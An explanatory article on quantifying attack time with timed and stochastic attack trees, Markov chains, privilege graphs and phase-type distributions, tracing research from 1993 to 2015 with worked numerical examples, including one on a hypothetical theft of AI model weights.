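# Timed and stochastic attack trees: estimating how long an attack takes with Markov chains and priced timed automata

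## Attack trees and the question of how long an attack takes

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could reach a hostile goal, such as opening another person's safe or copying a secret file. The goal is the root of the tree. The analyst splits it into the sub-goals that would achieve it, and keeps splitting those until the remaining actions are too simple to be worth dividing. These actions are the leaves, called basic attack steps. Timed and stochastic attack trees add a duration (often a random one) and a cost to each leaf, so an engineer can estimate how long the whole attack will take, what a faster attack would cost, and how likely the attacker is to finish before somebody notices.

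Attack trees came from fault trees, which reliability engineers have used since 1961 to trace a system's failure back to failures of its parts. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) dates the first security version to Weiss in 1991 and the name "attack tree" to Salter and colleagues in 1998. Most people nevertheless credit the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, whose short magazine article *Attack Trees* (1999) is still the easiest introduction.

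### Gates, and calculating from the leaves up

Schneier's example is opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or have it installed badly so that he can open it later. Any one of these is enough, so an OR gate joins them. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief must both listen in and get the owner to say the numbers aloud, so an AND gate joins these two steps.

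An analyst who has values for the leaves can work upwards to the root. If each leaf is marked "possible" or "impossible", an OR gate is possible when any child is, and an AND gate only when all of them are. With costs, an OR gate takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND gate the sum. In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more and the necessary bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief can hire thugs to make threats instead. Much of the method's practical value lies in showing when a countermeasure raises the cost of an attack by less than expected.

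Probabilities go up the tree in a similar way. *Time-Dependent Analysis of Attacks* (Arnold, Hermanns and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a bank robber who breaks in, opens the safe and escapes. He opens the safe either by cutting it or by getting both the key and the combination. The chances of success are 0.63 for the break-in, 0.87 and 0.63 for the two halves of the key-and-combination route, 0.8 for cutting, and 0.99 for the escape. An AND gate multiplies its children's probabilities, so the robber gets both the key and the combination with probability 0.87 × 0.63 = 0.55. An OR gate fails only if every child fails, so the safe opens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.55)(1 − 0.8) = 0.91. The robbery succeeds with probability 0.63 × 0.91 × 0.99 = 0.57.

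That calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the robber can try both ways into the safe. The steps would not be independent if, say, one careless employee were the source of both the key and the combination. Kordy and colleagues describe an alternative, due to Yager, in which the attacker picks the option with the best chance. The OR gate then takes the larger of 0.55 and 0.8, and the final result falls to 0.50. Both calculations are valid, but they describe different attackers, and the same choice arises when time and money are added to the tree.

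### What the simple calculation gets wrong

Schneier gave the rules informally. In *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), Mauw and Oostdijk formally defined a tree as a set of attacks, where each attack is a collection of basic steps and a step may occur more than once. Trees with the same set of attacks are equivalent, even if their shapes differ. A quantity can therefore be calculated from the leaves up only if regrouping a tree without changing its attacks leaves the answer unchanged. Mauw and Oostdijk show that this holds if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. Minimum cost meets this condition, since x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z).

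The calculated cost of defending against every attack can change when an analyst rearranges a tree into a list of attacks. In a tree that needs step x and then either y or z, where blocking any single step costs $5, blocking x stops both attacks for $5. Adding up the cheapest defence against each attack gives $10, because the sum includes x twice. The probability rule "1 minus the product of failures" can also give a different number after this rearrangement, for much the same reason.

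Shared steps cause a related problem. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, describe an intruder who must get past a turnstile and then through a locked door. Distracting the guard ($30) deals with the turnstile, sneaking in behind an employee ($80) deals with the door, and a forged badge ($100) deals with either. Working up the tree gives min(30, 100) + min(100, 80) = $110, but one badge opens both, so the cheapest attack costs $100. Listing the successful attacks first, adding up the cost of each and taking the lowest total avoids this error. *How hard can it be?* (2024) does this for a tree of a real intrusion campaign from MITRE's catalogue of attacks. According to *Attack tree metrics are operad algebras* (2024), the upward pass is quick, while the calculation over whole attacks is NP-hard in general, which means that no known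 method stays fast on every large tree.

For estimating time, the most important omission is the order of steps. Mauw and Oostdijk deliberately leave it out and treat an attack as an unordered bag of steps. But Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019) point out in *Beyond 2014* that Schneier's own trees already relied on order, since a thief has to get access to a hard drive before he can read a file on it. Later researchers therefore added a SEQ gate (many write SAND), which needs all its children in the given order. SEQ and AND gates give the same cost but can differ in shortest time. Steps under an AND gate can run in parallel, so the total time is that of the slowest step, whereas under a SEQ gate the durations add up.

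### An example: copying the weights of an AI model

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as a target for everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states, but reports no confirmed public case of their theft as of December 2025. There are therefore no public measurements of how long such a theft takes. The numbers in the following example are round figures invented to make the arithmetic easy, not estimates of any real company's security.

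| Step | Mean duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gain a foothold inside the network | 10 days | $20,000 |
| Get access to the weights with stolen credentials | 20 days | $30,000 |
| Get access to the weights with an exploit | 5 days | $250,000 |
| Copy the weights out | exactly 10 days | none |

The root is a SEQ gate over foothold, access and copying. The access stage is an OR gate over using someone else's login details and running a program that exploits a software flaw. The durations of the foothold and of both ways of getting access are random, with the means in the table. Copying always takes ten days, because it depends on the size of the file and the speed of the line.

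An untimed analysis of this tree shows that the attack is possible and that the cheapest route, through stolen credentials, costs $50,000. The route through the exploit costs $270,000, and nothing in an untimed analysis favors it. But the exploit route is faster, taking 25 days on average compared with 40 for stolen credentials. An attacker who starts both routes at once spends $300,000.

### Why "can it succeed?" is a weak question

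Arnold and colleagues write that "when given enough time, any system can be compromised." CyberScoop's *NIST engineering guide update provides advice for securing legacy IT systems* reports that the US standards agency's guide to resilient systems is based on a similar assumption, that a skilled and determined adversary will get in however good the design. If so, knowing that an attack is possible tells a defender little, because the same is true of nearly every system worth attacking.

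Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because attackers run out of money or lose interest, and defenders close holes. In many timed models, the modeller also assumes eventual success by giving every step a duration that is certain to end. The practical point still holds, since a secret that loses its value in a month needs protection for a month, and an attack that is certain to work but takes three years is no threat to it. Schneier wrote that "security" has little meaning without "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" The patent application he filed in December 1996 already includes time, beside cost and probability, among the values a node can carry, but in his article he works through only cost.

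Cost alone is also a suitable measure for only some attackers. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a practitioner's chapter on the method, notes that dollar figures assume an attacker who hires others to do the work, and that an estimate of time per node may be more useful for a skilled intruder working alone. A better question is whether an attacker can succeed by a given time, at a given cost, and before a rival, since an attack usually has one. In an example from Arnold and colleagues, a company releases an operating system, and intruders look for flaws while the developers hurry to fix them. A flaw is worth little to an intruder who finds it after the developers do.

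### Distribution functions, rates and Markov chains

The duration of an attack step can't be known in advance, so it is a random variable, and a single number such as the mean describes it poorly. The distribution function F(t) describes it fully by giving the probability that the step has succeeded by time t. F(t) starts at or near zero and increases with t. For a whole attack, the random variable is the time to compromise, measured from the attacker's first move until the attacker reaches the goal.

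The simplest useful shape is the exponential distribution:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate, or how often the event happens per unit of time, which equals one divided by the mean. The foothold in the example takes 10 days on average, so its rate is 0.1 per day. The formula gives a 9.5% chance of a foothold within one day, 63% within ten and 95% within thirty. Half of all attackers would have their foothold within about seven days, which is less than the mean because a few very long attempts pull the mean up.

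An exponentially distributed duration is memoryless. The chance that the attacker is still outside after s days is e^(−λs), and after s + t days it is e^(−λ(s+t)). Dividing the second by the first gives e^(−λt), the chance that an attacker who has already failed for s days will fail for another t, which does not depend on s. An attacker who has been trying for a month is therefore as likely to get in tomorrow as he was on the first day. This is reasonable for attempts that each start afresh, such as sending deceptive emails to one employee after another. It is a poor description of work that accumulates, such as studying a program until a flaw turns up, and it is false for copying a large file, where an attacker nine days into a ten-day copy has one day left.

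One reason to use the exponential distribution is that experts can often give only a mean. Arnold and colleagues turn an expert's mean of t into an exponential distribution with rate 1/t, arguing that this is the "most random" distribution with that mean, the one that assumes the least further information. This is a sensible default when only the mean is known, but the mean itself may still be wrong.

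The other reason is that exponential durations fit together into a continuous-time Markov chain: a set of states with random jumps between them at fixed rates, where the future depends only on the current state. The smallest interesting chain has two states, "outside" and "foothold", and one jump from the first to the second at rate 0.1 per day. Within a very short stretch of Δ days, an attacker who is still outside gets in with probability of about 0.1Δ. If p(t) is the probability of being outside at time t, then

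p(t + Δ) ≈ p(t) × (1 − 0.1Δ)

and as Δ shrinks this becomes the differential equation p′(t) = −0.1 p(t). The attacker starts outside, so p(0) = 1 and the solution is p(t) = e^(−0.1t). The probability of having reached the second state is 1 − e^(−0.1t), which is the distribution function of the foothold again. The two-state chain and the exponential distribution are the same thing in two notations.

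We can add a third state, "access", to the chain. An attacker reaches it at a rate of 0.05 per day with stolen credentials and 0.2 per day with the exploit. An attacker who works on both at once reaches it at the combined rate of 0.25 per day, which takes four days on average. The time a chain takes to reach its final state has a phase-type distribution. Phase-type distributions can also approximate durations that are not exponential, including the fixed ten days of copying.

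The order of the steps also changes the result substantially in the longer chain. Work on access can begin only once the foothold exists, so an attacker with stolen credentials has a 0.40 chance of having both by day 20, averaged over every day on which the foothold might come. An AND gate would treat the two steps as running side by side and multiply their chances, 0.86 and 0.63, to give 0.55.

Specialists can make this mistake too. In the bank robbery example of Arnold and colleagues, three stages sit under a SEQ gate. They first treat it as an AND gate and get a probability of 0.57 for one unit of time, then report the same figure from their timed calculation. The timed figure should be about 0.28, because the stages run in sequence and their total duration can exceed one unit even when each stage takes less. The paper's general result is unaffected because it covers only trees without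 SEQ gates. It proves that the timed analysis of such a tree is equivalent to repeating an untimed analysis at each moment, with F(t) as the probability of each leaf.

### Three questions about the same tree

Once the leaves have durations and costs, an analyst can ask how the time to compromise is distributed. In the example, this is the probability that the weights have been stolen by day 15, day 30, day 90 and so on. That probability is zero up to day 10, however much the attacker spends, because of the time needed to copy the weights.

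A second question is how much an attacker must spend to finish before a deadline. If every step took exactly its mean duration, an attacker with 45 days would need $50,000 and one with 30 days would need $270,000. With 20 days, no attack could finish in time, even if the attacker paid for both routes. *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that annotated trees can reveal when time limits make attacks infeasible, as well as which attacks are cheapest and fastest. Analysts can find the cheapest attack with priced timed automata, which are state machines that have clocks and keep a running total of costs.

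The third question is how likely the attacker is to finish undetected. Answering it requires one more number, the detection rate, which is the chance per unit of time that somebody notices an attacker who has so far gone unseen. Taking longer then hurts the attacker even when there is no deadline. The exploit costs $220,000 more than the stolen credentials, but it gives him an average of 15 fewer days in which to be caught.

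## Security measured as time and effort, 1993–2006

Years before researchers assigned durations to the leaves of attack trees, reliability engineers asked how long a computer system would withstand an attacker. They already treated the time until a machine fails as random, with a distribution that gives the mean time to failure and the probability of completing a mission of a given length without a failure. In the early 1990s a group of mostly British researchers proposed treating a break-in as a kind of failure and measuring security the same way.

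The security ratings then in use did not estimate how much time or effort an attack would take. The best-known criteria, the US Defense Department's "Orange Book", ranked a computer system by the safeguards built into it. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) objected that this rank does not show how well a system will resist attack in use. A higher rank probably helps, but nobody could work out by how much, or be sure that the higher-ranked of two systems was harder to break into.

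### Effort in place of time

For several reasons, Littlewood and colleagues replaced time with effort, a quantity that combines the attacker's hours, money, skill and experience. A computer that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, but this is no evidence that it would resist an attacker. An attacker may also do much of the work on a different computer running the same software. Someone who hides malicious code in a program during its development does nearly all the work before the finished system exists. A bribe takes almost no time to offer, and its chance of success depends on its size.

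Let E be the effort an attacker needs for the next breach. The security function is

R(e) = P(E > e)

or the probability that the system survives an attack on which the attacker spends effort e. The distribution function is F(e) = 1 − R(e), as in the previous section but with effort in place of time. The hazard rate is the slope of F divided by R. It gives the chance, per unit of further effort, that an attacker who has failed so far now succeeds. For an exponential distribution it never changes.

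To estimate the calendar time until a breach, an owner also needs to know how much effort attackers will spend each week. Suppose a breach takes 100 hours of skilled work on average. If attackers together put in 5 hours a week, the owner can expect a breach after about 20 weeks, and if they put in 50, after two. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately left out the weekly effort because it depends on who takes an interest in the system, whereas R(e) describes the system's resistance.

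Littlewood and colleagues devote much of their paper to reasons the analogy might fail. A sensible attacker tries the most promising ideas first, so the hazard rate should fall as the good ideas run out. But an attacker also learns from failures, which should make it rise. For example, someone guessing among n passwords without repeating any has a 1/n chance of success on the first guess and a 1/(n − m) chance on the next guess after m failures. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two tendencies might roughly cancel, which would make the exponential a fair approximation, but they had no data to check this. They also noted that an owner who faces many attackers in succession, each of whom gives up quickly, may see a nearly exponential distribution even if no single attacker fits one.

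The exponential model also implies that enough effort will always breach a system, although an attacker may reasonably believe that some systems will never be breached. For several independent attackers, the model gives the probability of no breach as R = e^(−λ × total effort), so a thousand people who each try for an hour are as dangerous as one person who works for a thousand hours. This is hard to believe if all thousand try the same few tricks. Attackers also invent attacks that neither they nor the owner had imagined at the start, so there is no fixed list of possible attacks to assign probabilities to.

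Littlewood and colleagues advised starting with systems that need only modest security, since only those suffer enough breaches to study. Reliability engineers had already failed to verify extremely low failure rates in software. The advice was sound, but it leaves out the heavily defended systems whose owners would most want a measurement.

### The privilege graph

Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche, at the LAAS research laboratory in Toulouse, turned the idea into something a computer could calculate in *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security* (1996). They drew a system as a privilege graph, in which each node is a set of privileges, such as those of one user or of the administrator. An arrow from X to Y means that someone with X's privileges has some way of getting Y's, for instance by guessing a password.

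Many arrows come from useful features rather than mistakes. On the Unix systems of the time, a user could list trusted colleagues in a file named .rhosts, and they could then use the account without its password. If Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, Carol can reach Alice's account through Bob's, although Alice never agreed to it. An administrator can't remove every such arrow without making the system unpleasant to use, so he needs to know which ones matter.

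Dacier and colleagues compared the graph to a maze with transparent, locked doors. The intruder sees only the rooms next to those he has already entered, remembers every door he has passed, and can work on several locks at once. The time needed to break each lock is exponentially distributed, with a rate assigned to that lock. The intruder's progress is then a continuous-time Markov chain in which each state is the set of privileges he has collected so far.

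In their worked example, an ordinary user can take over user F's account directly in a week on average. But the calculated mean time to reach F is only 0.31 weeks, because the user can also get there in six easy steps through other people's accounts. Another user needs about two weeks to reach F, although each route alone would take more than four. This is because the rates of parallel attempts add up, as with the two ways of getting access in the previous section.

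### Calculating the mean

The group calculated the mean time or effort until the chain reaches the target. Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche called this the mean effort to security failure (METF) in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*. The target is an absorbing state of the Markov chain, because the process stops there, and METF is the expected time to absorption.

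Consider an attacker in state k, with several attacks open to him. Attack i succeeds at rate λ_ki and leads to state i. The first success comes at the sum of these rates, so the mean wait in state k is

E_k = 1 / (sum of the rates λ_ki)

The first attack to succeed is attack i with probability P_ki = λ_ki × E_k. Exponential durations have no memory, so the attacker's prospects after that depend only on the new state. If m_k is the mean effort needed from state k, then

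m_k = E_k + (sum over i of P_ki × m_i)

with m = 0 at the target. This gives one linear equation for each state, and solving them together gives METF.

Without the copying stage, the weights example from the previous section has three states: outside, foothold and access. The attacker gets a foothold at rate 0.1 per day and then uses stolen credentials to get access at rate 0.05. Suppose he can also get access from outside by bribing an administrator, which succeeds at rate 0.02, or after 50 days on average if he tries nothing else. From the foothold, the mean remaining time is 1/0.05 = 20 days. From outside, the mean wait for either the foothold or the bribe is 1/0.12 = 8.3 days, and the foothold comes first with probability 0.1/0.12 = 5/6. The mean time to access is therefore 8.3 + (5/6) × 20 = 25 days, compared with 30 days without the bribe.

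### Attackers who forget

This calculation assumes that the attacker stops trying to bribe anyone once he has a foothold. Ortalo and colleagues called this the memoryless attacker, who chooses only among attacks from the place he has just reached. Their "total memory" attacker keeps every earlier option open. Both kinds of attacker have exponential attack durations, which are memoryless in a different sense. In the example, the total memory attacker continues with the bribe while he looks for credentials, so the mean time from the foothold is 1/0.07 = 14.3 days, and the total mean time falls to 20.2 days.

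The gap becomes much wider if the system has a tempting route that turns out to be slow. Suppose there is no bribe, but the attacker can take over a second account. This takes 10 days on average, and gaining access from that account takes another 100. The table gives the mean time to access in days.

| Ways in | Memoryless attacker | Attacker with total memory |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold, then stolen credentials | 30 | 30 |
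| The same, plus the bribe | 25 | 20.2 |
| The same, plus the slow account (no bribe) | 65 | 26.0 |

Adding the new vulnerability more than doubles the memoryless attacker's mean time, because half the time he enters the slow account and never goes back. A defender using this measure would conclude that the vulnerability had made the system safer. For the attacker with total memory, a new route can only shorten the mean time, and Ortalo and colleagues reported that his mean is never longer than the memoryless attacker's. He is more realistic, but his mean takes more computation because his states are sets of privileges, and twenty accounts can form more than a million sets.

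### Thirteen months on a real network

Ortalo and colleagues tried the measures on a network of more than a hundred workstations and about 700 users that held no critical information and where security was not a main concern. Their software searched the shared file system every day from June 1995 to the end of July 1996 for 13 common kinds of Unix vulnerability, built a privilege graph from what it found, and calculated the measures for each of 385 days. The attacker was any registered user. The targets were the superuser account, which has complete control, and the privileges of the system administrators' group.

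One user's carelessness could change METF noticeably. In October 1995 a user let everybody write to his .rhosts file. For the superuser target, total-memory METF fell by 27% and memoryless METF by 8%. For the administrators' group, total-memory METF fell by 5% but memoryless METF rose by 13%, the same misleading effect as in the table. Two months earlier, another user had given nearly six hundred people a way to attack him, which added 3,445 routes to the administrators' group. Memoryless METF for that target more than doubled. Total-memory METF should have fallen, but the graph was too large to calculate it, as it was for that target during most of the experiment.

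Simpler measures did worse than METF. The length of the shortest route changed only three times in thirteen months, and the number of routes often changed without making much difference to the attacker. The scanning programs of the day produced plain lists of vulnerabilities, which would have raised alarms constantly. METF showed the few changes worth an administrator's attention, such as the day in March 1996 when everyone became able to attack the superuser directly and both versions of METF fell by 98%.

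These results support using METF as a warning signal, but they don't show that it predicts break-ins. Ortalo and colleagues checked whether METF moved in a sensible direction when the system changed. They never compared it with actual break-ins, which they considered too rare for that. They sorted the attacks into four levels of difficulty, each ten times harder than the one before, and called the assignments "rather arbitrary". The journal version, *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security* (1999), extended the monitoring to nearly two years. Ortalo and Deswarte applied the method to a medium-size bank agency in *Quantitative Evaluation of Information System Security Experimented in a Bank Organization*.

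### Students as attackers

To collect real attack times, Littlewood's group had suggested inviting "tame" attackers to break into a real system. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot in which researchers at Chalmers University in Gothenburg did this, working with Littlewood and Brocklehurst. The target was an ordinary network of 22 Unix workstations and a file server, which other people kept using during the pilot. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students with a particular interest in computers. They had normal accounts and physical access to the workstations, but the rules forbade them to work together.

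Each student described their background beforehand, filled in part of a report before, during and after every attack, and reported each breach at once. The system logged their commands as a check. Over seven weeks, 13 students sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, nearly half of them in the first few days. About two-thirds of the methods were standard ones that the students seem to have known already. Nine students tried restarting a workstation in a mode that gave them full control of it. All succeeded, and seven went on to control the whole system. One student recorded other people's keystrokes and collected 28 passwords, including the system owner's.

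The students' reports, on which any estimate of the time between breaches depends, were inconsistent and incomplete. Some students counted taking over a workstation and then the server as one breach, and others counted it as two. Some announced an attack and never mentioned it again, so nobody knows how long they worked on it or whether it succeeded. Olovsson and colleagues concluded that the totals meant little in themselves.

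In *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996), Jonsson and Olovsson described another experiment, in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while the researchers continuously recorded their activity. From this and similar experiments, they proposed that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, the attacker knows little, and any breach is mostly luck. In the standard attack phase, the attacker uses known methods and succeeds much more often. When those methods run out, the attacker enters the innovative phase and has to find something new, and the chance of success drops again.

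In the standard phase, the breaches looked statistically alike and the times between them looked exponentially distributed. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, repeated both findings and suggested that traditional reliability models could therefore apply to security. This was the first real evidence for the assumption behind METF, but it covers only the phase in which an attacker uses known tools against a system those tools can break. An attacker facing a well-defended network may spend nearly all of his time in the other two phases, the learning and innovative ones.

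Even if the duration of each phase were exponentially distributed, the duration of the whole attack would not be. Suppose learning takes 10 hours on average and the first standard breach takes another 4. The chance of a breach within the first hour is then about 1%, while a single exponential distribution with the same 14-hour mean gives 7%. The students were also legitimate users with physical access to the machines, working for a prize and without fear of arrest. Later researchers have measured attacks by real intruders, whose circumstances are very different.

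### Durations that are not exponential

If an exponential distribution fits only part of an attack, one remedy is a semi-Markov model. The process still moves between states with fixed probabilities, but the time it spends in each state can have any distribution. Madan, Trivedi and colleagues built such a model in the early 2000s for intrusion-tolerant systems, which are designed to keep working while partly compromised. Its states describe the condition of the system instead of the attacker's privileges. The system begins in a good state, becomes vulnerable, and comes under attack. It may then mask the damage, detect it and run with reduced service, shut down safely, or fail.

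Their mean time to security failure, or MTTSF, is the expected time until the system first enters one of the states that count as a failure. It is a sum over the other states:

MTTSF = sum over i of V_i × h_i

Here h_i is the mean time per visit to state i, and V_i is the expected number of visits to state i before failure. The V_i depend only on the jump probabilities and solve linear equations like those for METF.

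An invented example has three states before failure. The system stays good for 20 days on average and then becomes vulnerable for 5. With probability 0.6 somebody repairs the flaw and the system becomes good again; otherwise an attack begins. The attack lasts a day, and half the time the defenders defeat it and return the system to the good state. Each cycle ends in failure with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the system goes through an average of five cycles and two attacks before it fails. The mean time to security failure (MTTSF) is 5 × 20 + 5 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 127 days.

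Only the mean length of each stay enters the sum, so a modeller with little data doesn't need to know whether the 20 good days are exactly 20 every time or vary widely. But the modeller does need the jump probabilities, and these often depend on which of two events happens first, so the shape of the distributions can still affect MTTSF. *Intrusion process modeling for security quantification*, a later paper, uses uniform distributions in a semi-Markov model where the system may detect and interrupt the attacker. Suppose the attacker needs between 0 and 4 days and detection takes between 0 and 8, with all times in each range equally likely. The attacker then finishes first with probability 0.75. If the durations are exponential with the same means, 2 and 4 days, the probability is 0.67.

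### A formula for the time to compromise

Neither METF nor MTTSF gives an administrator a way to get the rates for a particular machine. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues at the Idaho National Laboratory tried to supply one in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2005, published in book form in 2006). They estimated a component's mean time to compromise from its known, visible vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill. They were interested in SCADA systems, the computers that supervise industrial plant such as power networks.

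The model combines three processes. The attacker may already have an exploit for one of the component's flaws. If he doesn't, he may be able to write one for a known flaw. If that fails too, he has to find a new flaw or wait until somebody else does. The mean is

T = P₁t₁ + (1 − P₁)(1 − u)t₂ + (1 − P₁)u t₃

where P₁ is the probability that he has a ready exploit, u is the probability that he can't write one for any known flaw, and t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the mean times of the three processes. P₁ is 1 − e^(−vm/k) for a component with v known flaws and an attacker with exploits for m of the k flaws in the public catalogues. Skill enters through m, u and t₂, since a better attacker has more exploits and wastes less time on flaws he can't use.

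In one example, an expert has exploits for 450 of 9,400 catalogued flaws, needs one day to use a ready exploit and 5.8 days to write a new one, and can write one for any known flaw (u = 0). If a component has ten flaws, the probability that the expert has a ready exploit for it (P₁) is 0.38, and the expected time to compromise it (T) is 4.0 days. If the owner repairs nine of the ten, P₁ falls to 0.05 but T rises only to 5.6 days, because the expert needs just one flaw.

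McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006), in *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System*, modelled a real system with a compromise graph, whose nodes are stages of an attack and whose arrows carry the expected times between them. The security improvements they studied removed 86% of the system's vulnerabilities, but the estimated time to compromise rose by only about 3 to 30%, depending on the target and the attacker's skill. An owner who counted repaired flaws would have thought the system far safer than the time estimate suggests. The increases in time are calculated, and nobody tested them by attacking the system before and after the repairs.

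### Attack trees as Petri nets

Dalton and colleagues (2006) applied these methods to attack trees by translating the trees into generalized stochastic Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which take tokens from some places and put them into others. In a generalized stochastic Petri net, a transition happens either at once or after an exponentially distributed delay. Each basic attack step becomes a timed transition that puts a token into a place when the step succeeds. An AND gate becomes an immediate transition that needs a token from every child, and an OR gate lets a token from any child through. Each possible arrangement of tokens is one state of a continuous-time Markov chain, which existing software could analyse. Dacier and colleagues had used the same method for privilege graphs ten years earlier, with a program that derived the chain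 from a Petri net automatically.

For example, an AND gate might have two steps that run in parallel and last 10 and 20 days on average. The first step to finish does so after 1/(0.1 + 0.05) = 6.7 days on average. With probability 2/3 it is the 10-day step, which leaves another 20 days on average, and with probability 1/3 it is the 20-day step, which leaves another 10. The mean for the gate is therefore 6.7 + 13.3 + 3.3 = 23.3 days. Using only the mean of each step would give 20 days, the longer of the two, which is too low because the 10-day step sometimes finishes last.

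The translation's main attraction is that it is mechanical, but the chain can grow quickly, since thirty parallel steps have about a billion combinations of finished and unfinished. The exponential assumption also remains, so an analyst has to approximate a fixed duration, such as the ten days of copying, with a long series of short exponential stages.

### Means, and models built by hand

Most of this work reported a mean, which is a poor guide to whether an attack will finish before a deadline. Suppose two attacks each take 30 days on average, one with a single exponential step and the other with ten equal exponential steps in sequence. The probability of finishing within three days is 9.5% for the one-step attack and about one in nine million for the ten-step attack. A company that needs three days to find and remove an intruder should worry far more about the one-step attack, but METF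 is the same for both. The full distribution could have been calculated, since the rates that determine the mean in a Markov chain also determine F(t), and Littlewood and colleagues had defined R(e) as a whole function from the start.

The other shortcoming was the labour these methods required. The Toulouse software drew the privilege graph automatically, but it recognised only 13 kinds of Unix flaw, and people still had to choose the difficulty of each attack. To calculate an MTTSF, an analyst had to choose the states and jump probabilities for each system, and a compromise graph for one control system was of little use for another. An attack tree with timed leaves is easier to reuse, because an analyst can replace one branch and keep the rest. This helps only if the analyst can calculate the distribution for each branch separately and then combine the results, without first building the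 chain for the whole tree.

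## Attack trees turned into Markov chains, 2010–2015

An analyst does not have to draw a new Markov chain by hand for every system if the attack tree determines the chain. The French electricity company EDF already had a method of this kind for equipment failures, called Boolean logic driven Markov processes (BDMP), which its engineers used on nuclear plants, substations and data centres. Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou (2010), in *Beyond attack trees*, adapted it to model attackers.

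A BDMP looks like an attack tree with a few extra arrows, called triggers, that put steps in order. Each leaf is a small Markov process that is either idle or active. A leaf that a trigger points to stays idle, and the attacker doesn't begin work on it, until the part of the tree where the trigger starts has succeeded.

One example is an attack on a remote access server, a computer that lets staff dial in to a company network by telephone. The attacker dials numbers until a modem answers, which takes about 28 hours on average. He then guesses passwords (2.8 hours on average), tries to trick somebody into revealing one (55 hours) and looks for a software flaw (2.8 hours, plus another 2.8 to exploit it), all at the same time. The whole attack takes about 30 hours on average and succeeds within a day with probability 0.55. Dialling takes up 28 of the 30 hours, and a password that nobody could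 guess would delay the attacker by only about three hours.

To keep the calculation small, Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou ignore steps that no longer matter. For example, an attacker who has guessed the password gains nothing from a software flaw, so the program stops following that branch. They proved that this leaves the probability of success unchanged as long as a completed step stays completed. With n alternative steps, the program follows n sequences instead of a number that grows exponentially with n.

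They also recognized that an attacker who tries everything at once may be unrealistic, so they used a "phase" leaf to limit the time spent on a group of techniques. For example, the attacker tries passwords for a while, then turns to software flaws whether or not the passwords worked. Another kind of leaf succeeds with a fixed probability when it becomes active and otherwise never succeeds, so a BDMP can describe an attack that fails permanently.

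### Gates as operations on random times

Arnold and colleagues modelled their SEQ gate on the trigger, but treated the tree differently. Each leaf has a probability distribution for its duration, and each gate combines its children's distributions into one. An analyst can therefore work from the leaves up to the root, as with costs, but calculates a distribution at each node instead of a single number.

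Let X₁ and X₂ be the durations of two independent steps, with distribution functions F₁ and F₂. An OR gate finishes when the faster step does, so its duration is min(X₁, X₂). An AND gate has to wait for the slower one, so its duration is max(X₁, X₂). Under a SEQ gate one step starts when the other ends, and the duration is X₁ + X₂. The distribution functions are

OR: F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₁(t))(1 − F₂(t))

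AND: F(t) = F₁(t) × F₂(t)

SEQ: F(t) = ∫ F₁(t − x) f₂(x) dx, for x from 0 to t

In the SEQ formula, f₂ is the density of X₂, which is the slope of F₂. The integral goes through every duration x that the second step might have, and asks how likely it is that the first step took no more than the remaining t − x. (The published version has F₂ where f₂ belongs.)

In the earlier example of two steps that take 10 and 20 days on average, the probability of finishing by day 20 was 0.55 under an AND gate and 0.40 under a SEQ gate. Under an OR gate it is 0.95.

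### The phase-type formula

The SEQ integral is easy to compute for two exponential steps, but it becomes cumbersome when a tree has SEQ gates inside other gates. Arnold and colleagues avoid integrals by giving every node a small Markov chain whose time to its final state has the distribution of the node's duration. They use only chains without loops, whose distributions they call acyclic phase-type. This class includes exponential distributions and can approximate any continuous distribution arbitrarily closely. Analysts can also fit these chains to measured durations when these are available.

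Two things describe such a chain. The row of numbers α gives the probability of starting in each state, leaving out the final one. The matrix A gives the rates of the jumps between those states, and each number on its diagonal is minus the total rate of leaving that state. The distribution function is then

F(t) = 1 − α e^(At) **1**

where **1** is a column of ones and e^(At) is the matrix exponential I + At + (At)²/2 + (At)³/6 and so on. The row α e^(At) contains the probability of being in each unfinished state at time t. Multiplying by **1** adds these up, and subtracting the total from 1 leaves the probability that the attack has finished.

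In the example of the stolen model weights, suppose that the attacker tries stolen credentials and the exploit at the same time once he has a foothold. The states are "outside", which he leaves at rate 0.1 per day, and "foothold", which he leaves at the combined rate of 0.25. So α = (1, 0), and the rows of A are (−0.1, 0.1) and (0, −0.25). The probability of still being outside on day t is e^(−0.1t), and the probability of having a foothold but no access is (2/3)(e^(−0.1t) − e^(−0.25t)). This gives

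F(t) = 1 − (5/3) e^(−0.1t) + (2/3) e^(−0.25t)

for the time at which the attacker gets access to the weights. The mean is 10 + 4 = 14 days, and F(14) is 0.61. The table compares this attacker with one who uses a single route.

| Access to the weights by | Credentials only | Exploit only | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Day 14 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
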